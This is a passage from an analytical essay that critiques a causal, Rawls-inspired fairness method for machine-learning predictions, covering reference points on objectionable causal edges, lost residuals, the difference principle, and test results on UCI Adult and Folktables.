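| X4 | Reference point for X1; recomputed X2 |
| Y | Reference points for A, X1 and X2; recomputed X3 and X4 |

One variable can therefore take several values in a single prediction. The model for X2 uses the recorded value of X1, but the models for X4 and Y use reference points in its place, and these may differ from each other. This is why Tang and colleagues attach reference points to edges instead of variables.

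The analyst changes only the inputs used to make a prediction, and leaves the applicant's file, the training records and the fitted models as they are. An analyst who changes their mind about an edge therefore doesn't have to retrain anything. In their presentation slides, Tang and colleagues contrast this choice of inputs with earlier proposals that constrain a model's parameters.

In their own implementation, each node has a small neural network with two hidden layers. For an invented graph of 1,024 variables with about 102 connections each, one prediction took roughly 7.67 million multiply-and-add operations, the same as for an ordinary network of similar size. The next section covers the search for suitable reference points, which repeats this computation many times.

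### Three applicants and a lost residual

A smaller example shows what the recomputed values do to individual applicants. Let A be 0 for women and 1 for men, C a measure of schooling, and M a measure of work experience. The true process, which the fitted models have recovered exactly, is:

- M = 2A + C + u
- Y = A + M + C

The residual u is the part of a person's experience that sex and schooling do not explain. It may reflect extra shifts, unusual ability or luck. The analyst objects to both edges from A, one to experience and one to the final score. P and Q are women, R is a man, and all three have the same schooling.

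| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, u | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 1, 3, 0 |
| Recorded M | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Original score | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Score with A = 1 on both edges | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Score with A = 0 on both edges | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| With A = 1 and u kept | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| With A = 0 and u kept | 8 | 6 | 6 |

With A = 1, the model recomputes everyone's experience as 2 + 3 = 5 and everyone's score as 1 + 5 + 3 = 9. This is the intended result for Q and R, who differ only in sex and now have equal scores. But P also gets the same score as Q, even though P built up two more points of experience than women with that schooling usually do. With A = 0, P's score drops from 8 to 6, although P never had the advantage that the analyst wanted to remove.

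Tang and colleagues do not discuss this loss, but it follows from their worked example. They describe a process in which every variable has its own noise term, then give prediction equations without noise terms. Omitting the noise is normal for the outcome, since nobody knows in advance how chance will affect an applicant's repayment. But the recorded values of X2, X3 and X4 already included each person's residuals, and recomputing those values discards the residuals. Even X3 loses its residual, although both edges into it are neutral.

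Algorithm 1 uses the value that the input "would have taken", which could also be read as including the person's residual. But the worked equations leave the residual out, and Tang and colleagues describe an implementation in which networks predict each node from its direct causes, with no step for estimating residuals. If their program does restore residuals, the published description omits a step that changes people's scores.

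The bank from the earlier sections would feel the effect strongly. Suppose it objects to the edge from sex to work history and uses "man" as the reference point. The model then assigns 4 + 0.5 × education years of work to every applicant, whatever their file shows, and the chance of repaying becomes

0.50 + 0.02 × education + 0.03 × (4 + 0.5 × education) = 0.62 + 0.035 × education.

The bank wanted to remove the effect of sex on work history, but it now ignores each applicant's work history, so everyone with four years of education scores 76 percent. The woman the bank refused gets this score, but so does a man who worked for only two of the last ten years and whose recorded history gives him 64 percent. A woman with the same education who worked for seven years would drop from 79 to 76 percent.

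The loss also matters for fair equality of opportunity. None of the variables in the example measures talent or willingness to work, so if either has affected someone's experience, the evidence is in u. A fourth applicant, S, is a man with the same schooling and residual of 2 as P, and his original score is 11. With A = 1 on both edges, P and S both score 9 without their residuals and 11 with them. Both versions give them the same prospects, as Rawls's principle requires if u measures talent and effort. Without residuals, though, they score no higher than Q, who accomplished less. Rawls's principle doesn't forbid this, but his theory makes people's claims depend on what they do under public rules, and here P's extra work doesn't raise P's score.

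The residual u can also include things that do not deserve protection, such as the advantage of having an uncle who owns a factory or the effects of any injustice that the graph leaves out. An analyst who thinks recorded experience is too tainted to use can class the edge from M to Y as objectionable and defend that decision. The published equations, however, remove the residual without anyone having judged it.

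The loss occurs only when an objectionable edge leads to a variable between the starting variables and the outcome. If the analyst objects only to A→Y, everyone's experience stays as recorded and P keeps the two points. In some of Tang and colleagues' tests on UCI Adult, the objectionable edges include one from marital status to occupation and working hours, so the rule replaces each person's recorded job and hours with the model's predictions.

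### Putting the residual back

An earlier method keeps this information. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) also fit, without constraints, the linear model that Tang and colleagues later borrowed. They then estimate each person's residual by subtracting the experience the model predicts from the experience on file. For P this is 5 − (2 × 0) − 3 = 2, and for R it is 5 − (2 × 1) − 3 = 0. Finally, they recompute each person's experience with A set to a baseline value and add the residual back. With a baseline of 0, the three applicants score 8, 6 and 6. In a linear model, subtracting the unfair effect of being a man, which is 1 + 2 = 3 points, from R's original 9 gives the same scores.

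Chiappa and Gillam developed their method partly in response to the same kind of loss in Nabi and Shpitser's earlier method, which averages over every variable that the unfair influence has reached. Chiappa and Gillam object that this disregards what is specific to the individual. In the linear example, Tang and colleagues' recomputed value equals that average, so the objection applies to their method too. Outside linear models, a single predicted value can be worse than an average. Suppose a later step benefits only people whose M is at least 6, and u is +2 or −2 with equal chance. With A = 1 and C = 3, M is either 7 or 3, so half of these people qualify. A model that passes on the single predicted value of 5 would classify none of them as qualifying.

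Restoring residuals can preserve some of the effect of sex. Suppose that being a man adds one point of experience for people with little schooling and three for people with a lot, but the analyst's linear model estimates two points for everyone. Each highly schooled man's residual then includes an extra point that looks like personal achievement but comes from his sex, and restoring the residual keeps that point. To address this, Chiappa and Gillam add a hidden variable to represent the personal part and, during training, penalise the model if the variable's inferred values are distributed differently among women and men.

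The hidden variable also helps correct characteristics such as occupation, which have no number to subtract. The program infers likely values of the hidden variable from a person's file, generates a corrected occupation from each, and averages the resulting predictions. On UCI Adult, the corrected predictions were 80.2 percent accurate after 8,000 training steps and 79.4 percent after 15,000, compared with about 83 percent without correction. After 20,000 steps, accuracy fell to 74 percent, which Chiappa and Gillam compare to a dummy classifier. Nabi and Shpitser's method reached 72 percent on the same data. These figures suggest that a model can remove much of the unfair influence and still use most of the information in a person's file, but that it loses the benefit of that information if it is pushed too far toward equal residuals.

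Tang and colleagues could add such a step without changing the rest of their algorithm. It would take one subtraction and one addition for numerical variables. Non-numerical variables would require adding hidden variables, which would make the method somewhat less simple.

### Changing an input and changing a person's sex

Tang and colleagues distinguish their question from the one addressed by earlier causal methods. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner and colleagues call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person's protected feature been different. For Q, this test compares the actual score of 6 with the 9 that Q would have had as a man. For P, it compares 8 with 11. Both of P's scores include P's residual, because the test is about P rather than a typical woman with P's schooling.

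Tang and colleagues instead ask what would have happened if part of the mechanism had behaved differently. They acknowledge that their rule is technically an edge intervention, which Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) define in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* alongside the more familiar node intervention. A node intervention gives a variable a new value everywhere, while an edge intervention does so only along chosen arrows. If the analyst enters A = 1 on the edge to experience and A = 0 on the edge to the score, all three applicants score 0 + 5 + 3 = 8. This isn't the score Q would get as a man, since a man would have A = 1 on both edges.

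An edge intervention can also start from a variable other than the protected feature, such as height. Tang and colleagues apply the same value to everyone. With A = 0 as the reference point, R enters the model as a woman and Q enters unchanged. A counterfactual method usually starts by specifying a change, such as from female to male, whereas Tang and colleagues look for the reference values afterwards, based on whom those values benefit.

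The contrast with Chiappa and Gillam is smaller than this suggests. They too reset A only on the edges that create unfairness, A→M and A→Y. With the same reference value and the residual restored, both methods would give P, Q and R identical scores. Tang and colleagues also allow objections to edges anywhere in the graph, and they choose the values differently.

Tang and colleagues also count it as an advantage that their method does not require causal effects to be identifiable, that is, possible to work out from the available data. The program will produce a score either way, but they present that score as what would have happened if the objectionable component had been ineffective, which is a causal claim. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen explain why such claims can be hard to check. A randomised trial can in principle test the assumptions behind a node intervention. An edge intervention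 may require knowing how a person's experience responds to one value of A and how the same person's score responds to a conflicting value, and in general no experiment can reveal both.

### What the method takes for granted

The algorithms start from a causal graph supplied by the analyst, which Tang and colleagues assume is correct. An omitted edge can leave unfairness in place. In the example of the three applicants, if the analyst did not know that sex affects experience and entered A = 1 only on the edge to the score, R would still score 9 and Q only 7. This risk is real for UCI Adult, where different discovery procedures produce graphs with different edges.

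A model that predicts every outcome correctly may still not show the steps an analyst needs to judge. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses the distributive law of arithmetic to show that two models can respond identically to every node intervention yet contain different steps. For instance, one model might calculate weekly pay as the hourly rate times all hours worked, and another as the rate times basic hours plus the rate times overtime. At $20 an hour, 30 basic hours and 10 hours of overtime come to $800 in both models. If only the overtime rate is unfair, an analyst can correct it in the second model but not in the first, which has no separate step for overtime.

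Tang and colleagues say that their method may not be effective when the data contain few variables. The method also relies on the mechanisms being independent of one another, which may not hold when conditions change over time or when causes form a loop. They do not think their framework applies directly in those cases.

*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, a later position paper with Tang as first author, implies that these conditions are common. When one resident's income rises, the neighbourhood's economic standing can improve. That affects the prospects of other residents, whose incomes in turn affect the neighbourhood. A graph of one person's characteristics doesn't readily represent this feedback. Standard data sets also often lack the relevant variables. UCI Adult has no addresses, so an analyst who objects to the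 effect of poorly funded local schools on income has no edge to reset. A postcode would only partly fill the gap, because it is only a proxy for conditions such as school funding and air quality.

### Who decides which edges are objectionable

The algorithms also take the list of objectionable edges as given, and that list can decide who gets a loan. Suppose the bank accepts anyone who scores at least 9, and the reference point is A = 1 wherever the analyst objects to an edge. Tang and colleagues' published rule gives these scores:

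| Objectionable edges | P | Q | R | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 9 | R |
| A→Y | 9 | 7 | 9 | P and R |
| A→M | 8 | 8 | 9 | R |
| A→M and A→Y | 9 | 9 | 9 | P, Q and R |

The number of possible lists doubles with each disputed edge, so ten disputed edges give 1,024 possible lists. For UCI Adult, Tang and colleagues took the suspect edges from earlier papers and reported results for four combinations.

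People can agree on the graph and still disagree about which steps are objectionable. Chiappa and Gillam discuss admissions data from Berkeley, where 45.5 percent of the men and 30.4 percent of the women were admitted. The difference arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa and Gillam regard this effect of sex through choice of department as not unfair. Someone who believes that schools steer girls away from certain subjects might reply that the edge from sex to department choice resembles the one from sex to work history in the bank's graph. More admissions records would not resolve this disagreement, because both sides already accept the records.

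Tang and colleagues want ethics committees and social scientists to help with such questions. They argue that outsiders can examine a change to one edge more easily than an effect of sex that runs through many paths at once. This is an advantage, but collaboration doesn't determine whose view prevails when the collaborators disagree. A bank that makes the list itself has a motive to class profitable edges as neutral. An outside committee would lack that motive but might never hear from the people whose files it judges.

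Another option is to survey the public. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people which input features a decision-maker could fairly use, but a judgment about a feature does not determine how to treat the edges connected to it. An applicant may think it fair for a bank to consider work history but unfair that employers gave women less of it. A survey about edges would have to include both questions and describe the causal claims clearly enough for respondents to judge them. If several reasonable lists remained, a legislature or regulator could choose among them by vote.

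## The difference principle as a requirement, and the test results

An analyst who has decided which edges are objectionable still has to choose a reference point for each. Tang and colleagues base this choice on the difference principle. Their version, Requirement II, closely follows Rawls's wording. In practice, the analyst chooses the reference points that give the least advantaged the most favourable predictions.

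### What the principle compares

A hypothetical society has a poorer and a richer group of equal size, and only three economies are feasible. The numbers represent each group's average lifetime prospects.

| Economy | Poorer group | Richer group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Second | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Third | 11 | 60 | 71 |

The difference principle selects 12 and 30, because the poorer group does better there than in either of the other economies. Someone who valued only equality would choose 10 and 10, which leaves both groups worse off than they need to be. Someone who wanted the largest total would choose 11 and 60.

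Giving up 30 units for the rich to save the poor one unit may seem extravagant, but the principle rejects 11 and 60 only if no transfer from the richer group would help the poorer group enough, perhaps because the richer group would produce much less if it paid more tax. If the society could run the third economy, take three units from the richer group and get two of them to the poorer group, it would have a fourth option of 13 and 57, and the principle would favour that.

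The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* describes a more serious rival, which Rawls called restricted utility. A society first guarantees basic liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum income, and then maximises average well-being. If the minimum were 10.5, the society would choose 11 and 60. Rawls conceded that views of this kind are much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism. His main reply appeals to reciprocity. Both groups gain when the society moves from 10 and 10 to 12 and 30, but when it moves on to 11 and 60, the rich gain while the poor lose. He also expected the poorest people under restricted utility to become discouraged and withdraw from public life. This prediction might be wrong if the minimum is generous, but the argument from reciprocity doesn't depend on it.

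Rawls measured prospects by primary goods over a complete life, so a medical student living on $12,000 a year is not among the least advantaged, while an unskilled worker who has one good year may still be. The least advantaged group can also differ from one economy to another. Suppose fishers would have prospects of 9 and weavers 14 in one economy, and fishers 15 and weavers 8 in another. Under the difference principle, the first economy is better because its lowest prospect is 9 and the second's is 8. Anyone who had decided beforehand that fishers were the least advantaged would compare 9 with 15 and choose the second, where the weavers are worse off than anybody in the first.

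The size of the group matters too. If it is large and only its average counts, a gain to its better-off members can outweigh a loss to its poorest. For example, moving two people from 10 each to 4 and 20 raises their average from 10 to 12. According to *Who are the least advantaged?*, most writers have been content with a version called leximin, which compares the worst-off people under each arrangement, then the next worst-off if those are tied, and so on. The paper shows that several plausible definitions of the group lead to something close to leximin, as long as the ranking of alternatives never runs in a circle. Averaging remains possible if the group includes everyone below a cut-off that depends on the lowest level, such as twice that level.

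### Earlier methods for the worst-served group

Other researchers had already turned the difference principle into a rule for training models by applying it to the distribution of a model's errors. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) addresses services that work badly for a minority. Some of those users leave, so the service collects less data about people like them, and the next model works even worse for those who remain. The paper's method keeps the average error low for every group above a certain size, even when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group.

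Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) and Diana and colleagues (2021) studied the simpler case in which the groups are known. Three invented models, for two groups of equal size, show how their aim differs from others:

| Model | Error in group A | Error in group B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| K | 8% | 16% | 12% |
| L | 4% | 18% | 11% |

Requiring equal errors would select J, although K serves both groups better. Minimising average error would select L. Minimising the error of the worst-served group selects K, just as the difference principle selects 12 and 30. Diana and colleagues train such a model by repeatedly giving more weight to the groups with high errors. A follow-up by Diana and other colleagues, *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021), extends the idea to something like leximin, so that training also minimises the second-highest group error, then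 the third, and so on. The extension is delicate because a small mistake in estimating the highest error can change which models remain available for the next comparison.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), explain that such alternatives to equality are attractive because an institution can meet a demand for equal outcomes by making some people, or even everyone, worse off. They also warn that maximin rules, which make the lowest position as high as possible, may be applied in settings that differ from Rawls's "sometimes significantly, sometimes in subtle ways".

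The difference matters here because a low error rate is not a primary good. A bank that lends to a woman who can't repay has made an error, but she has still received the money. The group with the highest error rate may also be the better-off group. In UCI Adult, about 11 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men earn more than $50,000. A model that predicted a low income for everybody would be wrong about all of these people, so a worst-group method would focus on the men first.

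### The rule for choosing reference points

Requirement II avoids this particular problem because it concerns how favourable the predictions are, not how accurate they are. Tang and colleagues assume that a higher predicted outcome is better for the person concerned, and they choose reference points as follows:

reference points = argmax over f of the mean of Ŷ(f) among the least advantaged

Here f is a list of settings, one for each objectionable edge. Each setting must be a value that the variable at the start of the edge can take, such as "married" or "single" for marital status. Ŷ(f) is a person's predicted outcome when the model uses those settings, and "argmax" means the list that gives the least advantaged the highest average predicted outcome. The analyst therefore has to say who the least advantaged are, run the model for each of them under different lists, and keep the list with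 the highest average. The model then uses that list for everyone, including people outside the group.

For the bank, suppose that women are the least advantaged group and that the edge from sex to work history is the only objectionable one. There are two possible lists:

- With "woman" as the reference point, the predicted chance of repaying is 0.56 + 0.035 × years of education.
- With "man" as the reference point, it is 0.62 + 0.035 × years of education.

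If the women in the bank's records have four years of education on average, their mean prediction is 70 percent under the first list and 76 percent under the second. The rule selects "man", and the bank scores both women and men with the second formula.

The number of lists grows quickly as the analyst objects to more edges. One edge from sex and three from a marital status variable with five values would allow 2 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 250 lists, which a computer could try one by one, but a larger graph could have millions. Tang and colleagues therefore search by simulated annealing. In the usual form of this method, the program starts with an arbitrary list, changes it slightly and keeps the change if the average rises. If the average falls by d, the program keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. A change that lowers the average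 by 0.02 is kept about 67 percent of the time when T is 0.05, but only about 2 percent when T is 0.005. Accepting some losses early helps the program move on from lists that are better than any list one small change away but not the best overall, though a search of limited length may still miss the best list.

The rule departs from Rawls by fixing the least advantaged group before the search begins. In the example of the fishers and weavers, it would select the economy that leaves the weavers with 8. It also uses only the group's average, so it could allow a change that gives one woman a much higher score and her poorer neighbour a lower one. An analyst could reduce both problems by identifying the worst-off people again under each list and comparing them first.

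### A simulation of the earlier causal methods

Tang and colleagues first used simulated data to argue that earlier causal methods violate Requirement II. They generated data from the linear model with five variables and compared four sets of predictions. One came from an ordinary regression without fairness constraints, two came from the constraints of Kilbertus and colleagues, and one came from the method of Nabi and Shpitser. For each set, they approved everyone whose prediction was above a threshold, which they lowered from 1 to 0 to represent a resource going from scarce to plentiful.

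The disadvantaged group made up 40 percent of the population, but 43.9 percent of the people whom every model rejected at a threshold of 0.6 and 33.3 percent of those whom every model accepted at a threshold of 0.3. In a population of 1,000, this means that all four models rejected 293 of the 400 disadvantaged people (73 percent) and 375 of the 600 others (63 percent) at the higher threshold. At the lower threshold, all four accepted 272 of the 400 (68 percent) and 545 of the 600 (91 percent). Tang and colleagues conclude that the inequality does not benefit the least advantaged.

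To show that a method violates the difference principle, we need an alternative that would serve the disadvantaged better. Unequal shares alone are not enough. Suppose a lender can either approve 30 percent of disadvantaged applicants and 60 percent of the others, or approve 25 percent of both groups. If approval is a benefit and these are the only options, the difference principle favours the unequal option. The simulation does not include a better alternative for the disadvantaged, because Tang and colleagues did not run their own method on these data.

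The way they counted also makes the fairness methods look worse than they may be. Anyone whom every model accepts must also be accepted by the regression without fairness constraints. Imagine 100 applicants, 40 of them disadvantaged, and three fairness methods that all approve the same 30 disadvantaged people and 45 others, which is three-quarters of each group. If the unconstrained regression approves only 20 of those 30 but all of the 45, the disadvantaged make up 20 of the 65 people whom every model accepts, or 31 percent, compared with 40 percent of applicants. The unconstrained regression would cause the entire shortfall.

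The conclusion may still be right. The earlier methods remove an objectionable effect but don't search for the arrangement that would most benefit the disadvantaged, so they would satisfy Requirement II only by chance. This follows from how the methods work, and the simulation adds little support.

### Predicted incomes in UCI Adult

The test on UCI Adult did use reference points. Tang and colleagues trained their models on 32,561 records and tested them on 16,281, treating women as the least advantaged group. An "approval" is a prediction that someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For each set of objectionable edges, the table shows the reference points the search selected and the change in approval rates, in percentage points, from a model without fairness constraints. "Low" and "high" refer to a person's recorded income.

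| Objectionable edges | Reference points, in the same order | Women, low | Men, low | Women, high | Men, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex → income | Male | +0.6 | +0.1 | +2.9 | 0 |
| Sex → income, marital status → income | Female, married | +38.7 | +32.3 | +44.9 | +26.9 |
| The two above, marital status → job and hours | Female, married, married | +39.1 | +32.8 | +44.2 | +27.1 |
| The three above, marital status → education | Male, married, married, single | +48.3 | +46.3 | +42.6 | +29.8 |

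Removing the direct effect of sex barely changed anything. The large increases appeared once the model also treated everyone as married on the edge from marital status to income. The selected value for sex then switched from male to female, although the fitted model was the same. This could not happen in a purely additive model, where the best setting for one edge does not depend on the setting for another. Tang and colleagues use the result to argue that the remedy for discrimination against women is not always to treat women as men. Here the model treats everyone as female on one edge and as married on the other.

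This result also shows that a reference point has two effects. First, it removes the differences that the edge created. Any common value would do this, so entering "single" for everyone would have removed the difference between married and single people on that edge just as well. Second, choosing "married" gives single people the more favourable treatment. Tang and colleagues report approval rates only for the values that the search selected, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from removing an unfair influence and how much from raising scores in general. The 32-point increase for low-income men suggests that the general rise was substantial.

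The additional approvals of people with low recorded incomes are errors by the data set's own label. Of 1,000 women in UCI Adult, about 890 have low incomes and 110 have high ones. With the two edges from sex and marital status to income, the model would wrongly approve about 344 more of the 890 and correctly approve about 49 more of the 110. The error rate among women would therefore rise by about 30 percentage points. This would be a serious failure under a method that minimises the worst group's error but is a success under Requirement II, even though the method and the requirement both come from the difference principle.

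The comparison with Chiappa and Gillam's method raises the same problem. When Tang and colleagues ran that method, it reduced the already very low approval rate of women with low incomes. They describe this as making these women worse off, but the lower rate means fewer mistakes when the decisions are compared with the label.

A defender could dispute the label itself, since a woman may have a low income because of discrimination. This is a reasonable point about some of these women, but disputed influences would have to explain why almost two-fifths of low-income women, and almost a third of low-income men, do not earn more than $50,000. The test provides no evidence that they do, because the search selected the settings for being favourable, not for being true.

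High-income women's gain fell slightly as the list of objectionable edges grew, from 44.9 points to 44.2 and then 42.6. The rule allows this because it maximises the average for all women, and almost nine in ten women have low incomes. But the high-income women are the group the unconstrained model wrongly turned down, so they have the clearest complaint about its predictions.

### Public health coverage in three states

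In their second real data set, Folktables, Tang and colleagues predicted whether people with low incomes had public health coverage. They used survey records from 2021 for about 133,000 people in California, 67,000 in Florida and 64,000 in New York. The least advantaged were people with a disability or with difficulties in seeing, hearing or thinking. The analysis used the same causal graph and the same nine objectionable edges in every state, but the search selected different reference points. Five of the edges illustrate the pattern:

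| Edge | California | Florida | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex → income | Male | Female | Male |
| Marital status → income | Married | Separated | Divorced |
| Schooling → public coverage | Grade 5 | Grade 7 | Grade 5 |
| Hearing difficulty → employment | Without | Without | Without |
| Cognitive difficulty → employment | With | With | With |

The states may differ in how people get coverage. In 2021 Florida, unlike California and New York, had not extended Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, to most poor adults. But the search could also select different values even if the states did not differ in this way. If "married" gave an average prediction of 0.612 and "divorced" gave 0.611, a slightly different sample could reverse the choice. Tang and colleagues report the selected values but not how much anyone gained from them, so readers can't tell whether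 the states differ greatly or the values were nearly tied.

They do infer from the last two rows that the process discriminates less against people with cognitive difficulties, because the favourable settings are "with" a cognitive difficulty and "without" a hearing difficulty. But the search selects whatever raises the predicted chance of public coverage, and people without jobs may be more likely to have it. The setting "with a cognitive difficulty" might therefore be favourable because it lowers the predicted chance of having a job. The result would then indicate severe disadvantage in employment rather than leniency.

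Tang and colleagues' choice of group also departs from Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to define the least advantaged as people who take a full part in social cooperation and whose needs and capacities are within the normal range. He thought other principles, including fair equality of opportunity in health care, should determine what a society owes to people with severe disabilities. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, among others, have criticized him for leaving these people out of his measure of advantage. Someone who agrees with them may think the choice improves on Rawls, but it does not apply his principle. Rawls's restriction would not, however, exclude the many people in the survey whose difficulties do not stop them from working.

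### When a higher prediction is worth having

Both tests assume that a higher prediction benefits the person who receives it. In the bank example, whether it does depends on how many loans the bank can make. Changing the reference point from "woman" to "man" adds six percentage points to everyone's score. If the bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 75 percent, people with four or five years of education now qualify. If it has money for only 100 loans, they go to the 100 applicants with the most education under either reference point. The applicants' order stays the same in any additive model where a new reference point shifts all scores equally, including the example with P, Q and R. When the number of loans is fixed, removing the influence of sex may still have changed who gets one, but choosing the more favourable reference point does not.

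In a model that is not additive, the choice of reference point can change how applicants rank, sometimes to the detriment of the least advantaged. Suppose an employer has one job to fill and scores applicants by the formula 10 × A × skill + experience, where the reference point for A is either 1 or 2. A woman from the least advantaged group has a skill level of 2 and 15 points for experience. A man has a skill level of 3 and no experience. With A = 1, she scores 35 and he scores 30, so she gets the job. With A = 2, she scores 55 and he scores 60, so he gets it. Tang and colleagues' rule selects A = 2 because it gives her a higher score, even though she then loses the job.

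A favourable decision can also harm the person who receives it. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu and colleagues (2018) modelled how lending changes borrowers' later credit scores. They found that when a fairness rule leads a bank to approve more people from a disadvantaged group, the group's average score can fall, because borrowers who fail to repay end up with lower scores than if the bank had refused them.

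Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and failing to repay lowers it by 150. A loan then raises the expected score only if the chance of repaying is above two-thirds. Using the reference point "man", the bank puts that chance at 76 percent for everyone with four years of education. This includes the woman it originally refused, whose actual chance is 70 percent, and the man who worked for only two of the last ten years, whose actual chance is 64 percent. Her expected change is 0.70 × 75 − 0.30 × 150 = +7.5 points, and his is 0.64 × 75 − 0.36 × 150 = −6 points. The bank would need the accurate forecasts to know which of them a loan is expected to harm.

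Rawls's measure would count this harm, because it covers people's prospects over their whole lives. An analyst could come closer to that measure by maximising an estimate of each person's later income or credit instead of the immediate prediction. This would require data on what happens to people after the decision, which neither UCI Adult nor Folktables records.

### Whether Requirement II is a standard for outcomes

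Tang and colleagues turned to pure procedural justice because they saw no independent criterion for a fair prediction. But their rule for reference points seems to supply one: the average prediction for the least advantaged should be as high as possible. Anyone can state this criterion without describing how a person got their education or work history. The reference points are then a means of meeting it, and since simulated annealing may not find the best list, this looks like imperfect procedural justice.

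Tang and colleagues describe their requirements as demands on the data-generating process and deny that these are "standalone fairness criteria for the predicted outcome." A distinction that Hertweck and colleagues draw might support this denial. Under some theories of justice, such as equality, we can tell whether a distribution is just by looking at it, but under others, including maximin, we also have to know what other distributions were possible. A list of predictions alone therefore can't show whether Requirement II is satisfied. But a standard can depend on the available alternatives and still be independent of the procedure. Hertweck and colleagues put utilitarianism in the same category as maximin, for example, and Rawls held that utilitarians do have an independent criterion.

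A better reply is that the analyst sets the reference points once, for everyone, and then runs the procedure. Nobody adjusts an applicant's score afterwards, even if the result looks wrong. If a woman from the least advantaged group scores 62 percent and the cut-off is 75, she has no claim to a higher score under Requirement II. The reference points resemble tax rates, which a legislature chooses for their expected effects and which then apply regardless of what any one person ends up with.

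This reply works for individual applicants, as Rawls's own defence works for individual incomes, but the criterion still applies to the analyst's choice of settings. The comparison with taxes is also weaker than it looks, because after a legislature sets a tax rate, the final distribution still depends on how much people decide to work, save and spend. An applicant's file is already complete when the bank scores it, so the fitted model and the reference points determine the result. The analyst has even calculated some of these results in advance, to find which settings would give one group the best results.

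Tang and colleagues weaken the reply further by saying the method can also find reference points for "a specific individual". If a bank manager named a cousin as the least advantaged person, the search would select the settings that gave the cousin the highest score. The bank could then apply those settings to everyone and run the procedure as described. Fixing the settings once is therefore not enough to make the procedure fair. The bank also needs an independent reason for its choice of group, and Oba's test of whether the settings aim at a particular distribution for its own sake would still apply.

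Buijsman and Veluwenkamp raise a more general doubt about whether procedural justice needs a separate test. If Rawls is right that judging a procedure involves considering its outcomes, measuring the outcomes may be enough. They still think it sensible to keep the two apart while the question remains open. Tang and colleagues' method does need its procedural part, because it limits what the analyst may do to raise the average. Adding 20 points to every woman's score would benefit women more than most reference points would, but the method doesn't allow it, because it only permits setting common values on objectionable edges.

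Requirement II is therefore best understood as a standard for outcomes within procedural limits. This counts against the claim that the method is a case of pure procedural justice, but not necessarily against the method itself, since Rawls also used a standard for results when comparing economic systems. A regulator could make the procedure purer by holding a fair vote to choose one common value for each objectionable edge, without calculating who would gain. The model would still stop passing on the unfair differences, but the chosen value might not be the best one for the least advantaged.

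## What the principles would ask of collecting, labelling and synthesising data

Tang and colleagues' method starts from a finished data set, after somebody has decided what to record, whose records to keep and what counts as success. They apply their two requirements to the causes of people's features and outcomes, not to these decisions. Any Rawlsian demand on how records are made is therefore an inference from the principles. Researchers have published methods for some steps in making records, but these mostly aim to reduce errors or gaps between groups.

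### Choosing what to predict

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that health systems in the United States used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted to help the patients with the greatest needs, but the program predicted health care costs, which insurance claims already record. The study linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital to their diagnoses, test results and claims. At the score where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Removing this disparity would have raised Black patients' share of automatic enrolments from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

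Costs were a misleading measure of health needs because Black patients had worse access to care. On average, they had 58 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12 percent more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). A developer who compared the program's predictions only with actual costs could easily have missed the problem.

Fair equality of opportunity seems the natural principle here, though it needs adapting because Rawls defines it by comparing people with the same talent and willingness to use it, not the same medical needs. Since Rawls also connected health care with fair opportunity, we could extend the principle to require that patients with equal needs have equal prospects of getting help, whatever their race or income. Using cost as the label violates this requirement. Obermeyer and colleagues do not make this argument, but their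 comparison of patients with equal scores provides the evidence for it.

Applying the difference principle would mean finding which label leads to the best results for the least advantaged. Tang and colleagues' rule for choosing reference points can't be used for this, because it compares average predictions, and different labels have different units. A predicted cost of $8,000 is a larger number than a prediction of five illnesses, but that is no reason to prefer cost as the label. The analyst would need a measure that doesn't depend on the label, such as patients' later health. Even if selecting patients by cost saved enough money to treat more poor patients, that gain would not justify unequal opportunity under Rawls's ranking of his principles.

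Changing a model's inputs when it makes predictions could sometimes correct for a bad label. Suppose a patient's yearly cost is $2,000 × number of illnesses × access, where access is 1 for people who can easily see a doctor and 0.8 for everyone else. A patient with five illnesses and poor access costs $8,000, as does a patient with four illnesses and good access. If the analyst sets access to 1 for everyone, the predictions become $10,000 and $8,000, and the sicker patient ranks first. This works only if the records include both illnesses and access. But a developer who has records of illnesses can predict illness directly, without working out how access affects spending.

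A regulator could use a fair vote to choose between labels when several are defensible, as they are for a borrower who paid three months late. A vote could not make cost an acceptable measure of need, because cost is not one of the defensible labels.

### Collecting more records of the worst-served group

A model may make more errors about one group because it has seen few of that group's records, or because the task is harder for that group. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, address both causes while the model is still learning:

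1. Measure the current model's error for each group on a fixed set of comparison records.
2. Draw a new labelled record from the group with the highest error.
3. Adjust the model slightly to fit that record, then return to the first step.

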